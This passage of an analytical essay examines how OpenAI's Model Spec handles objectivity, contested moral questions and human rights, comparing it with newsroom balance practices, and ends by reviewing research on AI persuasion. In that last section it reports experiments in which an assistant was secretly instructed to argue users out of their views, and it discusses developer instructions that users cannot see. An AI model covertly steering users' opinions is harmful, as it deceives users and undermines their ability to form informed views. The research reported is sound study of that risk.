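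The exception therefore has to cover cases where reasonable people don't dispute the violation. If that only means most people agree, OpenAI has the same difficulty as the newsrooms that relied on consensus. The test that separated slavery laws from voter identification laws gives a better reason for treating some questions as settled. Defending slavery or genocide requires denying that some people's interests count equally, whereas both sides on euthanasia can accept that the dying woman matters as much as anyone and still disagree about what would be good for her. OpenAI gives no reason for classifying its examples as it does.

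Under the exception, OpenAI wants the assistant to "clearly state these are wrong" but doesn't require it to explain why, although a student writing an essay on the defenders of slavery would learn more from the explanation.

### Plain answers and "false neutrality"

OpenAI adds a broader rule because some easy moral questions don't involve human rights violations. When there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", the assistant should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". In the first example, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. OpenAI approves "Yes, of course they should!" and rejects a reply that begins by calling this a complex question with many perspectives. This silly example illustrates a real problem, since a model with a strong habit of balance may present both sides of anything that sounds like a question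 about who should be allowed to do what.

In the second example, a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person (refer to them as the wrong gender) if that would stop a nuclear war, and demands a one-word answer. OpenAI wants the assistant to answer "Yes", and rejects both "No" and a paragraph about how complex the question is. In February 2024, people had mocked Google's chatbot Gemini for answering a similar question by saying that nobody should misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

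This example is well chosen because the assistant can answer the question without taking a side on gender identity. Someone who thinks misgendering is a serious wrong and someone who thinks it is trivial can both accept it to prevent a nuclear war, which would kill millions of people, transgender people among them.

It also shows how much depends on what "valid" means. Immanuel Kant argued that you may not lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, and a strict Kantian might refuse to wrong one person to save any number of others. If every view defended by a serious philosopher were valid, the assistant would have to present this one. OpenAI evidently has a stricter standard in mind, perhaps that a sensible person would still hold the view after considering what is at stake.

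A standard that loose is risky because a model whose training made it highly confident that taxing the rich is just could dismiss the other side as having no valid perspective, and the rule alone wouldn't prevent that. OpenAI's examples would, because one of them treats taxes on the wealthy as an open question. Like decided cases in law, the examples in practice mark the boundary between contested and settled questions more clearly than the phrase "moral ambiguity" does.

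### Attention in proportion

Once the assistant has classified a question as contested, it must decide how much room to give each view. OpenAI tells it to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". If acceptance means acceptance by scientists, it usually matches the evidence on scientific questions, and the rule then resembles weight-of-evidence reporting.

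Evidence settles only part of a moral dispute, so an assistant has to rely more on how widely each view is accepted, and OpenAI doesn't say whose acceptance counts. About half of Americans support the death penalty for murder. Most of the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey considered it impermissible, and nearly every European government has abolished it. An assistant could give three quite different answers about capital punishment, each weighting views in proportion to their acceptance in one of these groups.

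The example on taxes avoids this difficulty by giving the sides similar space. The approved reply to a question about whether taxes on the wealthy should go up has about 55 words in favor and about 65 against, and ends with the point that the decision involves revenue, economic effects and values. Most of its claims are factual. It includes the claim that higher taxes could drive wealthy people to move their money abroad, but not how often this has happened or how much revenue governments have lost. The reply is balanced, but it wouldn't help a user who wanted to know whether the threat is serious.

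The reply is also lopsided in its moral arguments. It includes the argument that people with more money can afford to contribute more, but leaves out the counterargument that people are entitled to what they earn. The only arguments it gives against the tax are economic. A libertarian might reasonably feel that the assistant had presented her as worried about growth when her objection is about justice.

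OpenAI approves two replies to the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?" In one, the assistant denies having opinions and offers to present several perspectives. In the other, it begins "Hmm, I believe that it's a complex topic" and then gives one sentence to the supporters' view that affirmative action remedies historical inequality and one to the critics' view that it is discrimination. The second reply is more useful, and it shows that OpenAI doesn't require the assistant to deny having opinions. Neither reply mentions the law, although the rule calls for it and the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023. The examples are only sketches, and a developer who treated them as model answers would get replies less thorough than the rule describes.

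One example in the Model Spec concerns the jirga, a traditional council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. In the approved reply, the assistant explains that many people value jirgas for decisions they trust, especially where there are few courts, and that some rulings have been criticized for conflicting with national law or human rights standards. OpenAI rejects a reply that says modern courts should probably replace jirgas, calling it "judgmental".

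The approved reply is fair to jirgas but vague about the criticism of them. Some jirgas have ended feuds by ordering one family to give a girl to the other in marriage. The reply's phrase about human rights standards refers to rulings like this, but a reader wouldn't learn that from the reply. If the reader then asked whether it is wrong to give away a girl to settle a feud, the human rights exception should apply and the assistant should say yes. The assistant can describe jirgas respectfully and still condemn something a jirga has ordered, as long as it treats these as separate questions.

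### From the flat Earth to "blanket condemnation"

OpenAI published the first draft of the Spec on 8 May 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). That draft, *Model Spec* (2024), already had a section on taking an objective point of view, but the section did not sort questions by type or mention human rights. In commentary in a copy titled *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI predicted that this principle would be "the most contentious and challenging to implement", because people disagree about what is objective and true.

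The draft also had a section called "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In its main example, a user assumes the Earth is flat. OpenAI approved a reply saying that some people believe this but scientists agree the Earth is roughly a sphere, and rejected one that called the belief a misconception. When the user insists, the approved reply is "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!"

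The assistant has told the truth once by then, so this isn't quite false balance, but its last words suggest that the shape of the Earth is a matter of personal belief. OpenAI seems to have had doubts, since its commentary asked readers for feedback on how a model should avoid reinforcing misinformation. A more basic problem, which Stray identifies, is that an AI trained to have no effect on what people believe would have to lie to stop them changing their minds, because true information changes minds too. OpenAI's rule was about the model's aims rather than its effects, so it avoids the most serious part of this objection, though the two are hard for a model to distinguish during training.

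The draft was firmer about genocide. If a user asked whether genocide is ever justified, the assistant was to reply that it "is universally condemned and is never justified". OpenAI rejected the answer "As a large language model, I don't have opinions." The approved answer combines a moral verdict, that genocide is never justified, with a factual claim that everyone condemns it. The factual claim is false, since every genocide has had supporters who defended it. If the verdict depended on universal condemnation, it would weaken whenever someone defended a genocide.

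By April 2025, OpenAI had revised the *Model Spec* (2025) and turned the single example into a category. The revised text sorts questions by type and includes the exception for fundamental human rights violations, which the assistant should say are wrong without claiming that everyone agrees. It also uses the phrase "false neutrality." The flat Earth is now the standard example of a factual question, and the assistant should give the best-supported answer to such questions.

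OpenAI had also changed its position on persuasion. In a new example, a user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." OpenAI wants the assistant to make the case for taxes, and it marks the reply "You're entitled to your opinion, I'm not here to convince you!" as a violation. A year earlier, it had approved almost the same words as a reply to the flat-earther, although that user, unlike this one, had not asked for an argument.

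The 2024 draft told the assistant to "clearly explain the level of support for each view" and to allocate attention accordingly. The later rule on multiple perspectives keeps only the allocation, which looks like a loss. Schmid and colleagues found no evidence that viewers of a vaccine debate inferred the balance of support from seeing five advocates against one opponent, so readers may not infer it from paragraph lengths either. The experiments best support the instruction that was dropped, which was to tell readers how much support each view has.

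Between April and October 2025, OpenAI added a sentence after the rule about plain answers. Under it, the assistant may explain that some theories or practices lack factual evidence, but it "should not offer blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user". This works well for homeopathy. The assistant can say that trials have found it no better than a placebo without calling homeopaths frauds or urging the user to stop taking it.

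The sentence is harder to apply when a practice is both unsupported and cruel. Conversion therapy tries to change a person's sexual orientation. There is no good evidence that it works and considerable evidence that it harms people. In 2020, a United Nations expert called for a worldwide ban. A model could treat it as an unsupported practice and only set out the evidence, or treat it as a rights violation and call it wrong. The same section has a sentence to support each reply. The second reply is better when someone has forced the therapy on a teenager, but OpenAI hasn't said which rule takes precedence.

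The Spec has become bolder about atrocities. OpenAI now wants a verdict on a whole class of them, where it once had a verdict on only one. But over the same period it also brought back a milder form of the reluctance to persuade that produced the flat-earth reply.

### What a thousand people preferred

OpenAI has tried to find out whether the public shares its judgments. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes its study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different behaviour from a model. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies and explained their choices.

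OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four replies according to the Model Spec, and compared its rankings with those of the participants, who didn't read the Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on the sections about objectivity, fairness and expressing uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

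The 80 percent figure therefore measures agreement with a model's reading of the Spec, not with the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the text leaves a lot open and that a different model might rank the replies differently. It also notes that the ranking model had earlier learned from data about human preferences. That could raise the agreement, because the model may have been predicting what people like rather than applying the Spec. If the figure counts pairs of replies, two people ranking at random would agree half the time, so 80 percent is well above chance but less impressive than it first looks.

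OpenAI chose the prompts and accepted only participants who could read English. It asked them to judge each conversation separately, so nobody had to weigh, for example, a more persuasive chatbot against the danger of large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI also didn't show the participants its final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

The result on objectivity is encouraging but hard to interpret. People may have approved of balanced replies on subjects they care little about, while objecting to replies about politics and conspiracy theories, where a rule of objectivity matters most. An average can't show whether the objectors wanted more balance or less. Even complete agreement wouldn't prove that OpenAI had sorted the moral questions correctly, as CBS's 1967 survey of attitudes to homosexuality illustrates. But a company choosing a default for more than a billion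 people has good reason to learn which of its choices will seem strange to them.

OpenAI said it would change the Spec in response, and it credited public input for several edits in its notes on the September 2025 revision, including some in the part that contains the objectivity rule. The sentence against blanket condemnation closely fits the disagreement over pseudoscience, so it may well have come from the study, though OpenAI hasn't said so.

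### Science, deliberation and Wikipedia

OpenAI says it drew on frameworks that emphasise "fairness, balance, and the minimization of editorial bias", and it names scientific objectivity and deliberative discourse but not journalism. "Balance" and "editorial bias" are common terms in journalism. OpenAI may have borrowed them from there, or may only have used the ordinary English words for this problem.

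Scientific objectivity suits the part of the rule about factual questions, but experiments can't establish moral claims, such as that slavery is wrong. Deliberative discourse, in which citizens try to settle public questions by exchanging reasons, is more useful for moral questions. It explains why the assistant should present the strongest argument for each side, and it could also justify the human rights exception. People can deliberate together only if each accepts the others as equals, and a defender of slavery denies that some of the people affected are entitled to take part. This argument would give the exception a basis other than popularity, though OpenAI doesn't make it.

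The closest match in wording is Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, which OpenAI doesn't mention either. Wikipedia tells its editors to represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". OpenAI describes its core idea as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". Someone at OpenAI may have had the policy in mind, but similar wording is weak evidence of borrowing because so many institutions write rules like this.

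Wikipedia's policy and OpenAI's Model Spec differ most sharply on genocide. Under Wikipedia's policy, which uses genocide as an example, an article shouldn't state that it is evil but may report that a particular person has described it that way. OpenAI wants its assistant to say in its own voice that genocide is wrong. Both rules make sense for their purposes. People read an encyclopedia article on the Rwandan genocide to learn what happened, and an accurate account will leave them in little doubt about its morality. But when someone asks an assistant whether genocide is justified, an answer that only quoted other people's opinions would sound evasive.

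Wikipedia's policy is clearer than the Model Spec about how much weight to give each view. Editors must weigh a view by its prevalence in reliable sources, and the policy explicitly excludes its popularity among the general public or Wikipedia's editors. An assistant following this rule would know how to treat the claim that the Earth is flat, however many people came to believe it. The rule would help less with capital punishment, where reliable sources are divided and include philosophers, courts and religious authorities. But it would still rule out using opinion polls to weigh views, which OpenAI's phrase "level of acceptance" does not.

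### Who can switch the default off

Wikipedia calls its neutrality policy non-negotiable, and editors cannot vote to suspend it for an article. OpenAI made objectivity a default that users and developers can explicitly override. If a user asks for an argument that cities should ban buildings above three storeys, or that Stalin was a good leader, the assistant should write it. In OpenAI's approved answer about Stalin, the assistant also states that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. The human rights exception is in the same section, so it is formally a default too, but separate rules against hateful content and violent extremism limit what users can get by overriding it.

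An override by the user is easy to defend, because a debating student who asks for one side of an argument knows that she is getting one side. Users have more reason to worry when the developer overrides the default. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks the assistant whether it believes in affirmative action, it replies "No" and argues that the policy fights discrimination by discriminating. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction, but allows it because OpenAI gives developers wide latitude. It also warns that some kinds of deliberate deception break its usage policies.

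In the April 2025 text, that latitude had no specific limit for ChatGPT. By October, OpenAI had added that where people expect objectivity, above all in ChatGPT, the assistant must not let third parties introduce "biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions". This protects people who use ChatGPT directly, but not someone using another company's study app built on the same model. She can't ask for the default back if she doesn't know the company has removed it.

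Users can also try to force an opinion out of the assistant without changing its instructions. In OpenAI's example, a user says he will be punished unless the assistant picks a side. In the 2024 version, the approved reply says that the choice would be random and that he shouldn't read anything into it. In later versions, the assistant jokes that it is "flipping an imaginary coin" and answers yes. If the model does lean toward one side, the joke misleads the user by hiding that. OpenAI also wants the assistant to remind the user that the answer doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's view, but neither approved reply includes that reminder.

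## Newsroom practice and the Model Spec tested on the same cases

Newsrooms and OpenAI both treat some moral questions as contested and others as settled, but different people decide which are which, using different procedures. The table compares the usual practice of twentieth-century American newsrooms with the Model Spec.

| | American newsrooms | Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a question is settled | Editors, story by story and mostly by habit | OpenAI's staff when they write the rule, then the model in each conversation |
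| By what test | Mostly whether officials and other people with standing agree | Whether the question concerns a fundamental human rights violation or has no valid opposing view |
| How the line moves | Without announcement, often after officials or a profession change position | Through dated public revisions, and through training that the public can't see |
| Who can appeal | Readers can complain to the paper, which decides | Anyone can send feedback to OpenAI, which decides |

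OpenAI is more open about its procedure, though that doesn't guarantee that its answers are right. Any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and OpenAI says staff from many departments approve the final text. Constantin reports that with the October 2026 version, the company also asked the public where they disagree with the balance it strikes.

### The argument from precedent

The case for expecting trouble has four premises and a conclusion:

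1. Nobody can balance the sides of a question without first deciding that it has more than one side worth presenting.
2. American newsrooms made that decision largely by looking at whether powerful or respected people agreed.
3. In known cases this led them badly wrong, for example on homosexuality in 1963 and on Iraqi weapons in 2002.
4. OpenAI's rule requires the same decision, because the assistant has to treat euthanasia and slavery differently.
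5. OpenAI is therefore exposed to the same failures.

The known cases are a biased sample because critics collect failures. Nobody has counted the questions that editors sorted correctly by following general agreement, though there must be thousands. The known cases therefore show that this method can fail on important questions, but not how often it does.

The conclusion also assumes that OpenAI or its models will sort by agreement. There is some reason to think they will, since models learn from text in which common opinions appear more often than rare ones, and OpenAI tells them to give views attention partly according to how widely accepted they are. But the human rights exception doesn't mention acceptance. OpenAI also approves an answer about Tiananmen Square that describes the 1989 massacre and adds that China censors discussion of it, so OpenAI doesn't treat the Chinese government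 as the authority on what happened there.

Testing both procedures on particular cases is more informative than arguing about them in general. To test the Spec's rule on slavery in 1850, we can imagine a company writing the same rule then, surrounded by the opinions of its day. This is fairer than applying the current Spec, which was written later and already gives slavery as an example of a wrong. The newsroom in the test follows the habits that Hallin and Bennett described, even in 1850, when most real newspapers were openly partisan.

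### Slavery, segregation and waterboarding

In March 1850 the Senate debated whether to allow slavery in the territories won from Mexico. John Calhoun demanded protection for slavery there, Daniel Webster supported a compromise, and William Seward appealed to "a higher law than the Constitution" to keep slavery out. None of them proposed that Congress free the people already enslaved in the Southern states. An editor who limited his coverage to the range of views in this debate would have balanced the three senators' positions and treated anyone who wanted immediate abolition as a crank.

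For moral questions, OpenAI tells the assistant to present "laws, social norms, and varying cultural perspectives". An assistant following this instruction in 1850 would have reported that slavery was legal in fifteen states, that the Constitution required the return of people who escaped, that Britain had voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of its empire, and that American Baptists and Methodists had split over it. It would then have given the strongest arguments on each side without taking a side.

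That would have been false balance, but better than what most white Southerners could read. In 1835 a mob in Charleston burned abolitionist papers taken from the local post office, and many Southern postmasters afterwards refused to deliver such papers. An assistant that gave the abolitionists' best argument would have let readers see what the mob and the postmasters kept from them. The instruction to give views attention according to how widely they are accepted would have reduced this benefit, because few white Americans accepted immediate abolition and a poll at the time would probably have left out enslaved people.

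The human rights exception might or might not have covered slavery. There was no human rights treaty, but the idea of human rights already existed. In 1837 Angelina Grimké, an abolitionist from a slaveholding family in South Carolina, wrote that human beings have rights because they are moral beings. A company whose staff agreed with her would have told its assistant to call slavery wrong, while one that wanted customers in Charleston would more likely have treated slavery as a question on which the assistant should take no stance.

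By 1955 the Supreme Court had ruled against school segregation, and just over half of Americans had told Gallup they approved of the ruling. But officials were still divided. Southern governors and legislators were resisting, and President Eisenhower avoided saying in public whether he thought the Court was right. Both indexing and the rule about laws and norms would therefore have produced a balanced account of the dispute.

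By then, a company applying the exception could have cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 2 grants the Declaration's rights without distinction of race, and Article 7 promises protection against discrimination. A company willing to read these articles against the laws of 17 states could have called segregation a violation. It would first have had to reject the argument that separate schools treat both races alike, which the Supreme Court had accepted for more than half a century.

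Newsroom America reports that the newest version of the Spec includes a default on following relevant social norms, as part of acting with care. OpenAI probably has courtesy and professional practice in mind. But segregation was the relevant social norm in Jackson, Mississippi, in 1955, so it matters that a model doesn't apply this default to its moral verdicts.

The moral question about waterboarding in 2004 was comparatively easy. The United States had ratified the United Nations Convention against Torture in 1994, and under Article 2 no emergency can justify torture. The dispute was over whether waterboarding was torture. The convention defines torture partly as the intentional infliction of severe pain or suffering, physical or mental. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain had to match the pain of something like organ failure to count as torture.

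Newspapers responded by dropping the word "torture" from their own descriptions of the American practice. OpenAI's rule could easily have the same result. On sensitive subjects, OpenAI wants the assistant to use "subjective terms" only in quotations or with a named source. If "torture" counted as subjective, the assistant would write that human rights groups call waterboarding torture, much as the *Times* did. The exception would let it say that torture is wrong, but not whether anybody had committed it.

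But another OpenAI rule, under the heading "Uphold fairness", would help. The assistant should be consistent by "applying the same reasoning and standards across similar situations". OpenAI's example is giving two students the same score for the same proof, so applying the rule to politics takes some interpretation. If the rule does apply, the assistant must use the same word for an American interrogator as for a foreign one. It could also cite the convention's definition and the post-war convictions of Japanese soldiers.

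### Euthanasia, the punishment of gay people and factory farming

Today's cases are harder to mark, because nobody can look up how they turn out.

Both procedures handle euthanasia best. Courts, doctors, churches and disability groups disagree about it openly, so an editor would give several sides, and an assistant would describe the differing laws and traditions. The human rights exception doesn't change this, and it would cause problems if it did. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that states may allow medical help in dying if they have strong safeguards. In 2025 the UN committee on disability rights urged Canada to repeal the part of its assisted dying law that covers people who aren't close to death. A model told to condemn whatever a UN body calls a violation would have to approve of some of Canada's law and denounce the rest.

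Indexing gives opposite answers in the United States and Uganda about imprisoning people for gay sex. American courts and most politicians have abandoned such laws, so an American editor can treat one as an abuse. In Uganda, almost every member of parliament voted in 2023 for a law that punishes gay sex with life imprisonment and some cases with death. A Ugandan editor who followed those officials would treat the law's supporters as the consensus and its opponents as deviant.

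An assistant that followed the rule about context would report that more than 60 countries still criminalize homosexuality, that the others have repealed such laws or never had them, and that religious traditions differ. If it stopped there, a gay man in Kampala who asked whether the state should imprison him would get the kind of survey that OpenAI approves for euthanasia.

It is unclear whether the exception applies, since OpenAI's examples are genocide and slavery. OpenAI's earlier guidelines for ChatGPT, published in February 2023, are not reassuring, because they listed homosexuality, abortion and transgender rights as "culture war" topics, according to Fortune (2023). The guidelines handled genocide and terrorist attacks differently. The topic of homosexuality also includes several questions, and whether a church should marry same-sex couples is very different from whether gay people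 should be imprisoned.

The exception should cover the prison sentence for gay sex. Under the law, straight people can have a legal sexual relationship and gay people cannot, though supporters may say that it applies to everyone equally. Few supporters would accept prison for their own marriages if the majority were gay. OpenAI's existing wording allows this conclusion but doesn't require it.

Factory farming is the reverse case, because the wording settles the matter regardless of the moral truth. Farmers kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and a large majority live in intensive systems. American newspapers cover cruelty on farms and disputes over cage sizes. But hardly any officials want to abolish intensive farming, so indexing predicts that newspapers will mention abolitionists mainly when police arrest them for entering a farm.

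An assistant would describe the laws, such as the European Union's 2012 ban on the barest cages for hens, and mention that many Hindus, Jains and Buddhists avoid meat. The exception can't apply, because it concerns *human* rights. The test that separated slavery from voter identification doesn't help either. It depends on whether a defender must deny that some people's interests count equally, and people disagree about whether a hen's interests count at all. Defenders of slavery in 1850 also denied that the victims counted fully. Jeremy Bentham made this comparison in 1789, writing that the number of an animal's legs might one day seem as poor a reason for tormenting it as the colour of a person's skin.

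None of this shows that factory farming is as bad as slavery. A hen may have much weaker interests than a person, and someone can hold that view without prejudice. But if factory farming is a comparable wrong, both procedures would miss it for the familiar reason that the victims have no standing and can't be interviewed.

### Whether human rights depend on agreement

OpenAI has a good reply to the argument from precedent. Human rights are a standard of principle, so an assistant can apply them without relying on how many important people agree. Slavery violated human rights in 1850 whatever the Senate thought, and Grimké could see this without a human rights treaty.

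The history of the Universal Declaration partly supports this reply. Its preamble describes people's dignity as inherent and their rights as inalienable, which means that governments recognise these rights and don't create them. The Declaration also did more than record what powerful governments agreed to practise, since it condemned things that several of its supporters were doing when the UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1948. The United States voted for it while Southern states enforced segregation, and Britain and France voted for it while ruling colonies. South Africa, which was beginning to build apartheid, abstained.

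But the text also depended on agreement. It passed by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in a UNESCO inquiry into human rights at the time, reported that people with violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list so long as nobody asked them why. The declaration's omissions also match the opinions of 1948. It doesn't mention sexual orientation, and some of the governments that voted for it were imprisoning gay men.

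Later treaties often followed a change in opinion. States condemned racial segregation by name in a 1965 convention, a year after the US Congress banned it in public places. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee ruled that Tasmania's law against gay sex violated the right to privacy, but by then every other Australian state had repealed its own. International lawyers recognise a class of rules that no state may set aside. In 2022 the UN's International Law Commission listed the bans on slavery, torture, genocide and apartheid among them. But under the 1969 treaty that defines the class, a rule belongs to it only if "the international community of States as a whole" accepts it.

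So governments' agreement decides which rights get into a treaty and when, but it doesn't follow that agreement makes those rights valid. Once a principle is in writing, people can use it against the majority around them. Nick Toonen, the activist who brought the Tasmanian case, did so with a treaty from 1966 whose drafters had probably not been thinking of gay people. The editors of 1963 had no comparable text to cite against the psychiatrists. The exception is therefore less prone to the newsrooms' failures than a rule of consensus would be, as long as somebody specifies the principle.

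Where OpenAI states the exception, it names no treaty, court or other authority that decides what counts as a violation. One possible definition of "fundamental" is the list of rights in Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the 1966 treaty on which Toonen relied. Governments may not suspend these rights even in an emergency, and they include the right to life and freedom from slavery and torture. Under this definition, the exception would cover torture but not paid holidays. Privacy isn't on the list, so the exception would cover executing a man for gay sex but might not cover imprisoning him for it.

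The vagueness also falls short of OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI wants rules precise enough that one reader can answer a realistic prompt and another can recognise the answer as clearly following or breaking them. Two careful readers could disagree about the man in Kampala. OpenAI also writes that the Spec should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", and "fundamental human rights violations" is agreeable language. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many new examples in the October 2026 version have "overdetermined answers" and are little help with difficult cases. Genocide and slavery have the same defect as examples, since a model hardly needs a rule to get them right.

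### "Bothsidesism" and the case for staying out

Critics compared the Spec to bad journalism from the start. Reviewing the 2024 draft, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI seemed to think being objective meant expressing no opinions, an approach that others had disparaged as "bothsidesism". He also suspected that a view's popularity determined both how much attention it got and whether it counted as true. A commenter on the post thought the approach was typical of institutions that don't want to look biased, but inadequate when the stakes are high. The wish not to look biased is close to Tuchman's explanation of why reporters quoted both sides.

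The criticism fits the draft's reply to the flat-earther much better than its reply about genocide, in which the assistant did give a verdict. Mowshowitz called neutrality "perhaps even a reasonable default" and objected mostly that users couldn't override it. That objection largely no longer applies to the February 2025 version, which lets users override the objectivity rule, according to his *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

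His other criticism of the draft applies to any moral exception. A default on fairness and kindness let the model stay out of disputes except where it could label one side fair, kind or hateful, and he feared that people would use such labels as a "rhetorical cheat code". People can use a vague exception for "human rights" in the same way. Someone who wants an assistant to condemn voter identification laws has an incentive to call them a human rights violation, and so does someone who wants it to condemn abortion.

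OpenAI argues in its defence that a company shouldn't judge moral disputes for the people who use its products. It concedes that the assistant may stay neutral on things "some consider morally wrong or offensive", but holds that the goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". In 2026 OpenAI argued that training models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That argument concerns obedience, but the same worry applies to moral verdicts. In a passage of the October 2026 Model Spec quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency.

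This argument is persuasive about euthanasia. A woman deciding what she thinks about her father's wish to die has no reason to want OpenAI's opinion, and the company has no special competence to give one. But OpenAI has already judged slavery and genocide, and it also judges each time it classes a question as contested, so it can defend judging rarely but can't claim that it never judges. The example of the Southern editors of the 1950s strengthens the case for judging rarely, since their moral verdicts would have been worse than their neutrality.

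An assistant that rarely gives moral verdicts can still favour the status quo. OpenAI recognises this risk in a different rule, which tells the assistant not to avoid polarising topics because a refusal "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". A neutral summary of laws and social norms can have the same effect when nearly all of them favour one side, as they did on slavery in the American South and do on factory farming now. OpenAI could reduce this bias without adding verdicts by telling the assistant to choose moral arguments for their strength and to stop judging them by how many people accept them.

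## How an AI assistant's position differs from a newspaper's

The lessons of journalism apply to an AI assistant only as far as its situation resembles a newspaper's, and the two differ in several ways. A newspaper prints the same article for all its readers, usually under a reporter's name, and its critics can read it too. An assistant answers one person at a time, in private. It takes follow-up questions, argues either side on request, and may be following instructions from a company the user has never heard of. Some of these differences make a cautious default safer for an assistant than for a newspaper, and others make it more dangerous.

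### One default for a billion people

American newspapers often made the same mistakes, but each paper made its own decisions, so a few could avoid them. Knight Ridder's Washington bureau doubted the case for war in Iraq while larger papers repeated it, and a reader in Kansas City who distrusted the *Star* could buy *The Call*. OpenAI's default, by contrast, reaches more than a billion people. If the company wrongly classifies a question as contested, everyone who asks it under that default is likely to get the same kind of wrong answer.

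People can switch to another company's assistant, but they may find a similar rule there. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Anthropic thus relies on consensus more openly than OpenAI does, and consensus misled editors about homosexuality in 1963.

AI assistants have many users, but most of their conversations have nothing to do with public disputes. Anthropic sampled 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation, according to figures cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Newspaper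 readers see such subjects on nearly every front page. Still, with so many users, one conversation in 17 adds up to a great many.

### How far a conversation changes views

An assistant can answer a reader's objections, which an editorial can't. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues asked British adults how far they agreed with political statements before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. A conversation was more persuasive than a fixed message from the same model, by 41 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. Participants needed only two turns to collect their fee but averaged seven. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on behaviour, such as how much of a bonus people donated.

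In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of GPT-4o opposite moral principles. One reasoned from moral rules that people must not break (deontology), and the other favoured whatever produced the most well-being overall (utilitarianism). In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Each chatbot strengthened its own kind of moral thinking in the people who talked to it and left the other kind roughly unchanged.

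The second experiment had 274 American participants, some of whom used no chatbot. Afterwards, everyone rated 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, that the chatbots had not been told to discuss. The rule-based chatbot made people's moral thinking more rule-based, and that change was associated with less willingness to vote for each policy. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. The researchers inferred this link from a statistical model of indirect effects, which is weaker evidence than a difference in votes between the groups would be.

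*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) studied a smaller group of 53 people. Each person discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgment, and four with one that had no such instructions. They rated the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and didn't realise that the first was trying to persuade them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that people followed the model's advice about sacrificing one life to save five even when it gave no reasons.

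To study what happens outside such set tasks, Velez and his co-authors built their own assistant and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others had an ordinary assistant, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

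In a side experiment during the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced account of its pros and cons. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Experiment | People in the comparison | Shift soon afterwards | Shift later |
|---|---|---|---|
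| Moral scenarios, chatbot told to shift judgments | 53 | 0.74 to 1.58 | 1.04 to 2.07 over two weeks |
| Rule-based against utilitarian chatbot (Lyu and colleagues) | 124 | 0.90 and 0.98 | 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks |
| One open argument about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | 1,406 | 0.36 | Not measured |
| Favourable against balanced account of social media (Velez and colleagues) | 2,922 | 0.17 | 0.10 after three weeks |
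| Eight weeks of covert argument about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | 2,566 | 0.03 | Not measured |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies calculate them differently, and the largest come from the smallest samples. Lyu's participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some of the lasting effect may come from remembering the answers they had settled on. But even the changes in the middle rows are large for a conversation of a few minutes. If the basic income question had been on a ballot, the single open argument would have moved the vote by 21 percentage points and the eight weeks of covert argument by about one.

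The covert argument failed partly because it seldom came up. Four in ten people in that group never saw a mention of basic income, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When the assistant did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats gave the assistant more chances to raise it saw the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded.

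This is reassuring about assistants that slip politics into other conversations, but less so about moral questions, because the Model Spec's rule mostly applies when the user has raised the question herself. A woman who asks whether euthanasia is wrong gives the assistant an opening that the covert assistant usually lacked, and she is interested in the answer. The social media experiment is the most relevant, since its comparison group received the kind of balanced account that OpenAI recommends. Replacing that account with a favourable one changed people's opinions, and part of the change lasted at least three weeks. So a company's choice of balance over advocacy affects what people think.

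### Private answers and follow-up questions

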